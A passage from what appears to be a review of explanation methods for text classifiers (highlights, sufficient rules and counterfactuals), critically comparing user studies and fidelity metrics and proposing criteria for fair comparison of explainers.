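A reader can also understand an explanation correctly and still draw a conclusion that it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues tested this with 200 people, using models that predicted disease risk from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. The models were a logistic regression and a small decision tree, both simple enough to guarantee accurate explanations, so any false belief came from the reader. For each explanation, participants judged two statements, only one of which could be settled from the explanation.

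When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, 85% of participants answered correctly with a plot of how two measurements affected the prediction, 68% with a chart of feature importance, 53% with a counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Participants did worse when the explanation left the statement open and the right answer was "cannot infer". The highest share correct on these statements was 39%, with counterfactuals. For example, the feature-importance chart left open whether raising body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk, because it showed how much each measurement mattered but not in which direction. Similarly, a text highlight without positive or negative signs may mark "not" without showing which label the word supports.

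Participants who wrongly drew a conclusion from the feature-importance chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits. Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are also easy to over-interpret. The evidence for this general pattern is limited because the study tested only four types of explanation, each with its own statements, some of which may have been harder than others. The study also used tables of measurements, not text. But it shows that accurate explanations can mislead people who appear to understand them, and that a test of understanding should include questions the explanation can't answer.

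### Language models in place of people

Few counterfactual methods have been tested on people. A survey published in 2021 covered 100 methods, for all kinds of data, and found that the method itself had been tested with users in only 21% of cases. Only 7% of the papers compared methods in a user study. Domnich, Välja and colleagues cite these figures in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* and attribute the shortage partly to the cost of recruiting people.

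In a 2025 study, researchers tested whether language models could predict people's ratings of counterfactuals. They had 206 people rate 30 counterfactuals for tabular data on eight qualities, including feasibility, completeness, trust and overall satisfaction, a task that took 42 minutes on average. After removing ten unreliable respondents, they sorted the average ratings into low, medium and high and asked language models to predict the category. Guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 reached 63% without further training, and two versions of Llama 3 reached 85% after training on part of the ratings.

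The 85% accuracy is probably too optimistic for new explanations. The training data included the same counterfactuals with ratings for other qualities, and most of those ratings correlated. When the researchers kept whole counterfactuals out of training, the best model reached 81%. That model was right about trust only 50% of the time, both before and after training. This test included only six counterfactuals, so one could change the accuracy for a quality by 17 percentage points. Tastes also varied between people, and models trained on one person's ratings reached about 90% for three people but 66% for a fourth.

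Domnich and colleagues regard models that predict human ratings as a supplement to those ratings, not a replacement. They warn that developers might tune explanations for high predicted ratings rather than for the people who will read them. Even perfect predictions would not show whether an explanation helps anyone do a task.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* comes closer to measuring that, because it gives the prediction test to both human users and language-model judges. Using both makes it possible to check whether the same explanations help each group. They may not, because a judge that already tends to give the same answers as the classifier has little to gain from an explanation. A judge that receives importance scores as numbers instead of coloured highlights could also do well with an explanation that people misread.

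## What user studies found about the three forms

Highlights, sufficient rules and counterfactuals require different amounts of work from their readers. Suppose someone has read an explanation of "The food is good, not bad" and must predict f's label for other texts. For any text, the reader can add LIME's coefficients from the three-word calculation for the words it contains to the accompanying constant (−1/18), and predict a positive label if the total is at least 0.5. The sufficient rule {good} determines the label of every text that contains "good", but not of any other text. The counterfactual rule {good, not} determines only the original text's label after both words are removed.

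| New text | f's label | Adding LIME's coefficients | Sufficient rule {good} | Counterfactual rule {good, not} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not bad | positive | positive (0.61) | open | open |
| The food is bad | negative | negative (0.28) | open | negative |
| The food is not good | positive | positive (1.11) | positive | open |
| The food is great | negative | negative (−0.06) | open | open |

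A reader can get an answer for every text from the highlight, and all four answers are right, but they aren't guaranteed to be. The Shapley values for "The food is not bad", for example, add up to only 1/3. A reader who saw only colours couldn't add them up and would have to guess how the words combine. The two rules cover far fewer questions, but they need no arithmetic and the reader can rely on the answers.

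Counterfactuals may also lead people to consider more possibilities than causal statements do. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, describe eye-tracking experiments in which people looked at one image when they heard a causal statement and at several when they heard a counterfactual. Comparing possibilities could help a reader work out what mattered, but it takes effort.

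### Tests on text

Hase and Bansal made the most direct comparison on text. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each test used one kind of explanation and one kind of data, either sentences from film reviews or personal records from which a network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. After exclusions and some repeat tests, they had 2,166 answers from 39 tests.

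For forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. For counterfactual simulation, they predicted the labels of altered cases, first without and then with explanations of the originals. The table shows the change in accuracy between rounds, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, for both kinds of simulation combined. Accuracy before explanations averaged 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on personal records.

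| Method | What participants saw | Film reviews | Personal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five features with weights | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | A sufficient rule | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits leading to a counterfactual | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Prototype | The most similar known example, with important features | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
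| Composite | All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

None of the methods clearly helped on film reviews. The rule and the highlight differed by 0.7 points, far less than the uncertainty. Some conditions had about three participants, so even the intervals are rough. A study of this size could miss a difference of several points in either direction. Seeing every form at once didn't clearly help either. The one significant result in the table, for LIME on personal records (p = 0.014), would not be significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons, which requires p below 0.005.

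With both kinds of data combined, Anchors raised accuracy by only 0.9 points (± 10.5) in forward simulation, compared with 5.7 points (± 7.9) in counterfactual simulation. A larger gain might be expected in forward simulation, because rules should have their greatest advantage when readers have to apply what they learned from one case to another. Memory may partly explain the small gain, since participants could not look back at the explained examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

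One test sentence shows how each form can fail. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Participants had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. Anchors had returned the rule {bittersweet}, which no longer applied because the word was gone. LIME had given five words weights below 0.04, with a constant of 0.91, so participants couldn't tell from its highlight that replacing three words could flip the label. The decision-boundary method had produced a counterfactual that replaced three of the original words with "sappy", "link" and "unique", and it was hard to tell whether the test sentence resembled this counterfactual in the ways that mattered. After participants saw the explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were right, about as many as guessing would get.

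Explanations did better on "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the words LIME had marked as positive. With LIME or the prototype method, 5 of 6 answers were right, up from 3 of 6. Highlights may help most when an edit leaves the marked words unchanged, though six answers are weak evidence.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had already tested Anchors on users in 2018. Hase and Bansal point out that the study did not balance the cases between right and wrong predictions or require users to answer every question. Letting users skip questions suits rules, because users can see when a rule doesn't apply. This is an advantage for someone who can look for more information before deciding, but a fair comparison also needs the share of questions each group answered.

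Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, in *NOMATTERXAI*, tested a type of text explanation related to the sufficient rule. Their method replaces words that barely affect a classifier with words of opposite meaning, to show that the label stays the same "no matter what". For the user study, they changed the gendered words in 500 online comments and calculated how often each of three classifiers gave the same label as before. Crowdworkers read a sentence with this percentage for each of two classifiers and chose the one they judged less biased towards gender. The researchers discarded 29 of the 149 responses because they were rushed or failed an attention check.

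Participants did better than guessing on all three pairs of classifiers. The evidence for this was strongest for the pair whose measured bias differed least (by 4.8 percentage points) and weakest for the pair that differed most (by 16.4), the opposite of what one would expect if the explanations made bias visible. Participants also received one percentage per classifier, so the task was largely to compare two numbers. The study gives some evidence that laypeople can use a short statement about a classifier's behaviour over many texts. It doesn't show which form works best, because no participant saw a highlight or a counterfactual.

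### Rules on images and tables

The clearest result in favour of rules comes from a study that used images. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) adapted LIME, Anchors and LORE to work with concepts, such as the objects in a photograph or the topics in a text, instead of pixels or single words. It measured fidelity on both text and images, but its user study used only photographs, and the 18 participants were graduate students with experience of machine learning.

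In each of ten tests, a student saw a photograph, the classifier's label, and a randomly chosen explanation, either an Anchors rule or an attribution from another method, EAC. The student then judged whether five altered versions of the photograph would keep the label. With rules, students predicted that 60.0% of the altered photographs would keep it, and 72.0% of those predictions were right. With attributions, they predicted this for 57.0%, and 63.9% of those predictions were right.

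Liu and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty. If the students' 900 judgements were independent and evenly divided between the two methods, the 8-point difference would be about two standard errors, which is only borderline significant. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because answers from the same student tend to be similar. The scoring also ignored wrong "no" answers. Finally, the rules and attributions came from different methods, so they differed in more than form.

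Results for rules are less favourable on tabular data. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications each. One group worked alone, and another saw an AI's recommendation with its confidence and stated accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus an explanation, either an Anchors rule, a chart of Shapley values, three counterfactual applications, or three similar past applications. The AI was right about five of the eight loans.

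The researchers had predicted that the Shapley chart would lead to the most accurate decisions. The chart multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.4 (p = 0.035), and counterfactuals multiplied them by about 1.5 (p = 0.015). Neither result met the significance threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance to account for multiple tests. Rules had no detectable effect on accuracy. The AI's stated confidence affected people's behaviour much more than the form of explanation did. High confidence multiplied the odds that participants agreed with the recommendation by about 3.4.

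Rules did much better in Delaunay's study, which used a different task. The 280 participants estimated either a person's risk of obesity or a defendant's risk of reoffending from a table of facts about that individual. They then saw a model's prediction, usually with an attribution, a rule or a counterfactual, and picked the features they thought the model had used. Each combination of data, explanation and visual form had 20 participants, as did each of the two control groups, which saw no explanations.

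For obesity, the median precision of people's choices was 0.9 with rules, meaning nine tenths of the features they picked appeared in the explanation. It was above 0.5 with attributions and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, no better than in the control group. But this measures how closely people's choices matched the explanation they had just read. A counterfactual shows feature changes that would alter the outcome, but the model may also have used other features, so someone who understood the counterfactual perfectly could reasonably pick more. Participants never had to predict the model's output for a new person, the task for which a rule should be most useful.

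The best visual form also varied with the type of explanation. On the obesity task, people found more of the listed features when attributions and rules were shown as text, but did better with counterfactuals when they were shown as graphics. This makes it hard to compare highlights and rules fairly for text classifiers, because a highlight colours the review itself while a rule usually appears beside it.

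People can understand a rule and still be unsure how changing the input would affect the output. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people used a set of if-then rules to predict a system's recommendations quickly and accurately. They were slower, made more mistakes and found the task harder when judging whether a change to the input would alter the recommendation. The rule {good} has the same limitation, because it doesn't cover what happens when "good" is removed.

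### Counterfactuals on tables and images

Counterfactuals are meant to answer questions about such changes. Warren and colleagues tested them with tabular data and a simulated app that predicted whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Its five features were units drunk, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had eaten. During training, 127 participants judged 40 cases and received feedback after each one. During testing, they judged another 40 without feedback or explanations.

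One group received counterfactuals as feedback, for example that drinking 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. A second group received causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Average accuracy over both phases was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group. Accuracy was significantly higher with counterfactuals than in the control group (p = 0.003), but the difference between counterfactuals and causal explanations was not significant (p = 0.245).

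"Because he drank 4 units" explains one case and gives no condition that a reader could apply to the next driver, as Warren and colleagues acknowledge. It is closer to a highlight of a single feature than to a rule, so this result doesn't show how counterfactuals compare with rules. The counterfactual also gave a second value, on the other side of the limit, and its small advantage might come from that extra information rather than from its wording.

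Studies of different kinds of counterfactual also suggest that extra information matters. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues gave 252 people explanations of rejected loan applications. Each application contained four numbers. A point counterfactual gave one value for each feature that would lead to approval, such as an income of $854. A region counterfactual gave a range for each feature, such as $412 to $1,013, and guaranteed approval for any application whose values all lay within the ranges.

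Participants answered twelve questions about which changes would lead to approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature had the least room to change. Those shown regions averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for those shown points. The format of the explanation (numbers, sentences or a graphic) had no detectable effect on scores, but people finished faster with graphics (6.0 minutes) than with sentences (8.2 minutes).

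A region is a sufficient rule for the other label because it states conditions that guarantee approval. Anyone can check whether a new application meets them. People shown points had no such test, and 45 of 125 described judging applications by how close they seemed to the point, which is unreliable because a nearby application can still be rejected. However, VanNostrand and colleagues built many of the questions around the explanations' values, so people shown regions could often look up an answer that people shown points had to guess. The result is therefore better evidence that people can use a guaranteed range than that they learned how the model worked.

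Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, found much less difference when participants had to do something other than read off the answer. In their three-stage study, 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices from tables with ten features. They saw no explanation, Shapley values, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual, which gave ranges.

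| Stage | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate the true price after seeing the AI's prediction and any explanation | Intervals reduced error compared with no explanation |
| 2 | Estimate the true price and the AI's prediction before seeing either | No significant differences |
| 3 | Choose whether to rely on the AI or on one's own estimate | People with intervals chose the AI more often than people without explanations |

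The results of Röber and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that intervals are superior to the other explanations. In the first stage, the estimated reduction in error was 0.16 on a standardised scale for intervals (p < 0.05), 0.12 for points (p = 0.079) and 0.10 for Shapley values (p = 0.163). Only intervals differed significantly from the control group, but the three types did not differ significantly from one another. The first stage also doesn't separate understanding from reliance, because people could reduce their error just by staying close to the AI's prediction. The second stage, which better tests whether they had learned to predict the model, showed no benefit.

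Counterfactuals did better than attributions in the image study by Liu and colleagues, in which the same 18 students judged which altered photographs would get a different label. With LORE counterfactuals, the students predicted a different label for 36.1% of the photographs and were right on 97.0% of those. With attributions, the figures were 29.3% and 82.8%. The 14-point gap in accuracy is harder to explain by chance than the gap for rules. But students given attributions had to work out which combination of objects would change the label, while LORE counterfactuals gave them one.

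Cau and Spano also report a benefit from counterfactuals in a later analysis that separated the AI's right and wrong recommendations. On the usual reading of their coefficients, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. However, each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, and the researchers had not planned this analysis as a main test. They put more emphasis on counterfactuals encouraging people to follow correct recommendations.

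### What may carry over to text

Hase and Bansal used the same procedure for text and tables, and their results are a reason for caution in applying findings from tables to text. LIME, Anchors and the decision-boundary method all had better results on tables than on film reviews, although the uncertainty is too large to be sure of the difference for any one method. A likely reason is that a table has the same columns for every case. Someone who learns that income matters for one loan applicant can use this for the next, whereas "bittersweet" may never appear in another review. The studies of loans, house prices and drink-driving also used only four to eleven features, while a text classifier may respond to thousands of words and to their order.

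Ranges have no simple equivalent in text, because a reviewer can't adjust a word by degrees as a borrower can adjust the size of a loan. A reader couldn't judge the size of a change in wording from the distance between word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. Nguyen, Michels and colleagues show how poorly these distances work for opposites and alternatives. In one widely used set of embeddings, the distance is 3.9 between "pretty" and "ugly", 1.3 between "republicans" and "democrats", and 0.4 between "Monday" and "Tuesday".

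A guaranteed region may still keep its advantage over a single point if the region is defined by conditions on words. In the running example, f labels "The food is great, not awful" negative. A reader who judges by closeness would probably expect the same label for "The food is great, not bad", which differs by one word, but f labels it positive. The statement "any text without 'good' and without 'not' is negative" describes a region, and the reader can check whether a new text belongs to it. For a real network, the explainer could only estimate how often such a statement holds, so readers would also have to understand its precision.

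With tabular data, Warren and colleagues found that people predicted the app's decisions more accurately from features with two values, gender and a full or empty stomach, than from weight, units or drinking time. Accuracy also improved between phases only for the two-valued features, regardless of the explanation. Words also have two values, present or absent, which might make predictions easier for text, but combinations of words probably cause more trouble than the number of values each word can take. In the running example, a reader must notice that "not" matters only together with "bad".

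### Preference and performance

Hase and Bansal's participants rated LIME above both Anchors, which gives rules, and the decision-boundary method. They rated from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system made its prediction. On film reviews, LIME averaged 4.8 and the other two about 3.9. On personal records, LIME averaged 5.4, Anchors 5.0 and decision boundaries 4.6. These differences are uncertain, especially on text, where the interval for LIME was ± 1.5. They also come mostly from different people rating different forms, not from people choosing between them. Even so, they are weak evidence against the common claim that people prefer rules because rules are easy to read.

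Delaunay found some evidence in favor of rules. In his obesity task, people who had just read a rule reported understanding the model better than people who had seen attributions or counterfactuals. The difference did not appear in the reoffending task or in the final questionnaires on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The obesity result was the only significant one among his ten comparisons of explanation types on self-reported measures. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 40%.

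Findings on whether people like counterfactuals conflict more openly. Warren and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations (27.8 against 22.8 on a summed scale) and trusted the app more (26.2 against 20.2). Cau and Spano found that people considered counterfactuals harder to understand than charts of Shapley values. But the counterfactuals in Warren and colleagues' drink-driving app were single sentences with one change, while Cau and Spano showed people three complete loan applications with the changed values marked. People may well like short counterfactuals and dislike long ones, in which case changing one word of a text would be better than rewriting it freely. Warren and colleagues' counterfactuals were also compared with a weak alternative, since the causal explanations got lower average ratings than the bare statement that the driver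 was over the limit.

Rules can also make people feel that they understand a system without helping them predict it. Warren and colleagues describe a study of a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Rules that contrasted the advice with an alternative helped users identify the decisive feature and made them feel they understood the app better. But the rules did not help users predict the app's advice, and users tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. The finding about identifying features fits Delaunay's result that rules were very good at showing people which features to name.

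Hase and Bansal directly measured the link between ratings and performance. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 for an explanation was associated with a change in expected accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Higher ratings could therefore go with modestly better performance, but a developer couldn't rely on them to find the explanation that helps people most.

VanNostrand and colleagues found that, on their loan data, people who reported a better understanding or answered more confidently also got more of the twelve questions right. But their analysis pooled people who saw regions with people who saw points, and regions raised understanding, confidence and scores. Part of the link may therefore reflect which explanation people received rather than how well they could judge their own understanding.

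## Criteria for a fair comparison of explainers

Ideally, a developer choosing an explainer could consult one study that tests all the candidates on the same classifier and the same readers. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this than most studies. It tests nine explainers, includes a user study of four of them and has published code. However, its results don't support one of its main conclusions, that feature-based explanations (importance scores for words) have higher fidelity than rule-based ones. The reasons they don't show what a fair comparison needs.

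### Importance scores against rules

Cesarini and colleagues used 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. They trained three classifiers on word counts and explained the most accurate one, a linear support vector machine that classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly. This classifier multiplies each word's count by a coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They repeated the tests with the 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 most common words. For explainers that work on one review at a time, they averaged the results over 50 reviews.

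They scored attributions by faithfulness correlation, which tests whether the total importance of the removed words tracks the change in the classifier's output. They scored rules by

correctness = reviews the rule predicts correctly / all reviews.

| Words in vocabulary | LIME, correlation | SHAP, correlation | QII, correlation | Random scores, correlation | Anchors, correctness | Anchors, coverage |
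|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.02 | – | – | −0.82 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.94 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

QII (Quantitative Input Influence) is another attribution method.

The formula given for correctness can't be quite the one used. With 10,000 words, the average anchor covered 7% of reviews, so it can't have predicted 65% of all reviews correctly. The divisor was probably the number of reviews each rule covers, which would make correctness a measure of precision on real texts.

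Even then, 0.92 and 0.65 are on different scales. A useless attribution should have a correlation of about 0, but a useless rule should have a correctness of about 0.5, because half the reviews have each label. Cesarini and colleagues used both formulas to measure "completeness", a term from *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) for how well an explanation generalises beyond the case it was made for. Rule correctness, which they used for Anchors, does measure this, because it applies the rule to other reviews. It is therefore a harder test than faithfulness correlation, which only compares an attribution with altered copies of the review it explains.

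In the running example, "The food is good, not bad", the rule {good} and the exact Shapley values are both correct. The rule has a correctness of 1 on any collection of reviews, because f labels every text containing "good" positive. If the Shapley values are tested by removing each possible pair of the six words, only two of the fifteen pairs, {good, not} and {good, bad}, change the score, and the faithfulness correlation is 0.66. A reader who compared these two numbers would wrongly conclude that rules are more faithful than features.

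The choice of classifier also favoured importance scores. A linear classifier already consists of one coefficient per word, and Mardaoui and Garreau had shown that LIME approximately recovers such coefficients. The choice of classifier also affected the global surrogates, which Cesarini and colleagues did score with one formula, the share of labels that match the classifier's. Logistic regression scored at least 0.99 with every vocabulary, while a decision tree fell from 0.88 with 10 words to 0.76 with 10,000. But logistic regression is linear, like the support vector machine they explained, so it could copy that classifier almost exactly. If they had explained a decision tree, the tree surrogate would have had this advantage. Naive Bayes also gives a weight to each word, but it scored 0.86 with 10 words, slightly below the tree.

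Cesarini and colleagues avoided neural networks so that others could repeat the work without special hardware, and because simple classifiers are often nearly as accurate. These reasons are sensible, but a linear classifier has none of the interactions between words that make neural networks hard to explain. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests on a neural network, LIME's faithfulness correlation was only 0.02. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the network, but a figure of 0.92 on a linear classifier can't be assumed to hold for a neural network.

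Attribution methods also differed more from one another than from rule-based methods. With 100 words, LIME had a correlation of 0.94 and SHAP had one of −0.10. On a linear classifier, exact Shapley values measured against an empty text perfectly predict every fall in the raw score, so SHAP's near-zero correlation suggests that its settings did not match the test. Cesarini and colleagues also report that SHAP becomes intractable beyond 1,000 words because it needs more than 64 GB of memory. However, Ramon and colleagues ran SHAP on newsgroup messages with a vocabulary of 41,356 words in a few seconds per message, by altering only the words in each message. The limit therefore comes from the set-up, not from Shapley values themselves.

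Finally, Cesarini and colleagues left out counterfactuals because researchers evaluate them with different methods and measures, but the same is true of rules and attributions.

### What the 42 users saw

The user study had 42 participants, who took 13 minutes on average. They classified eight reviews as positive or negative, four without an explanation and four with an explanation from a different explainer each time. They then rated all four explainers' explanations of a ninth review from 1 to 5 and chose the explanation they trusted most for a tenth.

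| Explainer | Form | Scope | Satisfaction | Most trusted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Features | Global | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | Rules | Global | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | Rules | Group of similar texts | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | Features | Single text | 2.55 | 2 |

Participants tended to respond faster with rules and slower with features. Cesarini and colleagues concluded that Anchors was the most useful explainer, although only one participant trusted it most.

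Satisfaction depended much more on scope than on form. The two kinds of feature explanation averaged 2.80 and the two kinds of rule 2.79, whereas the global explainers averaged 3.00 and the other two 2.59. Feature explanations won the trust vote by 29 to 10, but almost entirely because of logistic regression. Participants' comments suggest that they were judging plausibility. Even some who chose the decision tree did so because its words were "really related to the movie".

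The published survey template raises further doubts about response times. It presents the decision tree as an instruction ("if..., choose positive/negative") but Anchors only as "explanation words", so participants may never have seen an anchor as a rule. Anchors also averaged fewer than two words, so people may have been faster simply because they had less to read. The reviews with explanations were different from those without, so some of the difference in response times could come from the reviews themselves. The study also judged usefulness by time alone, regardless of whether answers were correct.

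The trust question also required participants to choose one explanation. Sokol and Flach, whose framework the study otherwise follows, advise against forcing people to choose unless they find at least one of the explanations useful.

### Overlap with the true top words

Lopardo and Garreau compared LIME and Anchors with a single formula. Their classifier was a logistic model, so the true importance of a word is its coefficient times its weight in the text. If Anchors returned a rule with N words, they took the N words with the highest true importance and the top N words from LIME. They then calculated

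overlap = words in both lists / words in either list,

once for Anchors and once for LIME, and averaged the results over the test reviews.

| Reviews | LIME, overlap | Anchors, overlap | LIME, seconds | Anchors, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 3.83 |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 33.87 |

This comparison is better in some ways, because both explainers described the same classifier and could name the same number of words. But the classifier was again linear, and the formula tests a claim that Anchors doesn't make, since Anchors looks for a short sufficient rule rather than the most important words.

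Suppose a linear classifier adds 3 for "superb" and 2 for "good", and labels a review positive if the total is above 1. For "Superb soup, good bread", {superb} and {good} are both sufficient rules with a precision of 1. If Anchors returns {good}, its overlap with the top word, "superb", is 0, although the rule is true. Something like this may have happened often. The standard deviation of Anchors' overlap on restaurant reviews was 0.44. It would be 0.47 if 67% of the anchors matched the top words exactly and the rest had no overlap with them. Longer reviews usually contain more words that could each support the label, which may be why Anchors did worst on IMDB.

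In a purely additive classifier, the top N words at least make a good rule. Replacing a word in a rule with a more important one can't lower the rule's precision, provided the tester keeps or removes each word as a whole with the same probability. This no longer holds once words interact. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains "very" with "good" or "nice", or "not" with "bad" or "awful". For "Very good, nice, not bad or awful", the Shapley values rank "very" and "not" first. But the rule {very, not} fails when "good", "nice", "bad" and "awful" are all missing. If each of these stays with probability 1/2, the rule's precision is 15/16, or 0.94, just below Anchors' usual threshold of 0.95. The rule {very, good} has a precision of 1, yet the overlap formula would give it a lower score than {very, not}, which would get a perfect score.

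Lopardo and Garreau acknowledge that an anchor need not consist of the most important words. Their results are therefore good evidence that someone who wants a ranking of words shouldn't read an anchor as one, but much weaker evidence about whether the anchors were true.

### Turning one form into another

Ramon and colleagues' LIME-C and SHAP-C turn attributions into counterfactual rules by removing the top-ranked words until the label changes. The number of words removed, called the switching point, can be compared with the size of the counterfactuals that SEDC finds by direct search.

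Ramon and colleagues tested the three methods on 13 datasets, three of them text (tweets about airlines, tweets on various topics and newsgroup messages). For the texts, they explained linear and nonlinear support vector machines and allowed at most 30 words and two minutes per explanation. All three methods found counterfactuals for at least 98.9% of the texts, with a median size of one or two words. Removing words at random took a median of two or three words for tweets and eight to eleven for newsgroup messages. SEDC was the fastest, with a median of at most 0.19 seconds on newsgroup messages, compared with 2 to 4 seconds for the other two.

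The explainers differed most clearly on behavioural data with nonlinear classifiers. For Facebook users, SEDC found a counterfactual in 70.3% of cases and LIME-C in 92.7%. As in the running example, removing a single item often left the score unchanged, and SEDC reached its limit of 50 rounds.

Conversion puts explainers on the same scale, but it uses only the ranking of the words, so an attribution with badly exaggerated scores does as well as an exact one if the ranking is right. The result also depends on the target form. In the example with "very" and "not", removing both words changes the label and removing either one alone doesn't, so the top two words make a perfect counterfactual rule, even though they fell short as a sufficient rule. A tester should therefore describe the result as a score for the explainer together with the conversion, and rely on it mainly when readers will see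 the converted form.

### The criteria

All explainers should explain the same output of the same classifier on the same texts. The possible range of AOPC varies between classifiers, and an explanation of a score can differ from an explanation of a label. The texts should include some that the classifier gets wrong, since people most want explanations for those. A general claim about forms of explanation also requires testing several classifiers, including at least one neural network, because a single classifier may suit one form better than others.

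The tester should check each form of explanation against the claim it makes. Shanklin and colleagues showed that even two tests of the same highlight can rank explanations in opposite orders when the tests check different claims. Since testing each form on its own claim produces separate results, the tester needs a task that all the forms could help with, such as predicting the labels of new texts, to rank them. The tester should then report both the accuracy of the predictions and the share of texts for which the explanation gives an answer.

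Explainers should be compared using explanations of the same length and the same number of queries to the classifier. A longer highlight can score better on removal tests simply because it covers more of the text. More queries can also improve results. SHAP-C explained only 75% of one set of fraud cases with 5,000 altered copies per case, but up to 100% with 7,000. Comparing by query count is fairer than comparing by running time, which also depends on the hardware and the classifier's speed. Running time still matters to someone waiting for an explanation, so a study should report both.

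Faithfulness tests should remove words in more than one way, including at least one that no explainer used to produce or tune its explanations. Removing words can create unfamiliar texts, and it can also favour an explainer that uses the same removal method. For example, suppose a classifier requires both "very" and "good", and a review contains "very" five times. The rule {good} has a precision of 0.97 if the tester decides separately whether to remove each occurrence, as Anchors does, but only 0.5 if the tester keeps or removes all occurrences together, as LIME does.

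Every score should be reported with a random baseline and, where possible, the best attainable score. In Cesarini and colleagues' results, random importance scores had a correlation of −0.82 with the 10-word vocabulary. Random scores should average about 0, so the test was unreliable there, probably because most reviews contained only a few of the ten words. Without the baseline, LIME's −0.02 would look like a failure of LIME. The best attainable score shows how much higher an explainer could have scored, as with normalised AOPC.

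Explainers that sample at random need several runs with different seeds. Lopardo and Garreau ran Anchors 100 times on a review for which either {not, bad} or {very, good} was enough for the positive label. Some runs returned the first pair and others the second. Cesarini and colleagues compared explanations with those from a rerun and gave Anchors a perfect score for stability, so such a check can miss this variation. A fair comparison also needs enough texts, because with only 50, a success rate of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 percentage points.

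A comparison should count the cases that an explainer fails to explain. On the fraud data, SHAP-C found no counterfactual for any case with more than 12 active features. Its median switching point was still 1, as good as the other methods', because Ramon and colleagues calculated it only for cases that all the methods had explained. Readers can see these failures in the share of explained cases, which Ramon and colleagues reported separately.

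In user studies, the groups should differ only in the explanation they receive. They need the same texts, task, time and amount to read, with a control group that gets no explanation. Rules and counterfactuals should be shown to users in those forms, since otherwise the study isn't testing them.

A comparison should report faithfulness and user-friendliness separately, because a single average would let attractive explanations make up for false ones. An average can mislead even when it covers only faithfulness. Guo and colleagues summarise ten metrics by an explainer's mean rank, but at least six of the ten remove or restore features in order of importance, so an explainer that does well on this kind of test gets credit for it several times.

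### Fact sheets, toolkits and checklists

Sokol and Flach propose that every explainer come with a fact sheet describing its functions, operation, usability, safety and validation. The sheets cover some matters missing from the criteria above, such as whether explanations leak private training data and how much background knowledge a reader needs. Each sheet should also make clear whether it describes an algorithm or a particular program, because a program may lack properties that the algorithm has in theory.

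However, a fact sheet describes one explainer, and two sheets may report results from different classifiers and texts. Cesarini and colleagues' use of "completeness" also shows that one heading can cover two measures that aren't comparable. Sokol and Flach's requirement that different explainers should ideally give comparable explanations of the same case is also questionable. In the running example, making the sufficient rule {good} and the counterfactual rule {good, not} agree would make one of them false.

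Software can hold more of the conditions equal. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit that runs eight attribution methods on the same classifier and texts. It reports faithfulness, plausibility and complexity separately, where complexity measures how evenly the importance is spread over the words. When they tried it on film reviews with a multilingual encoder, a different method did best on each measure, which a single overall ranking would have hidden. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activations with those for a reference input, had the best overall faithfulness. Integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP agreed best with highlights drawn by people.

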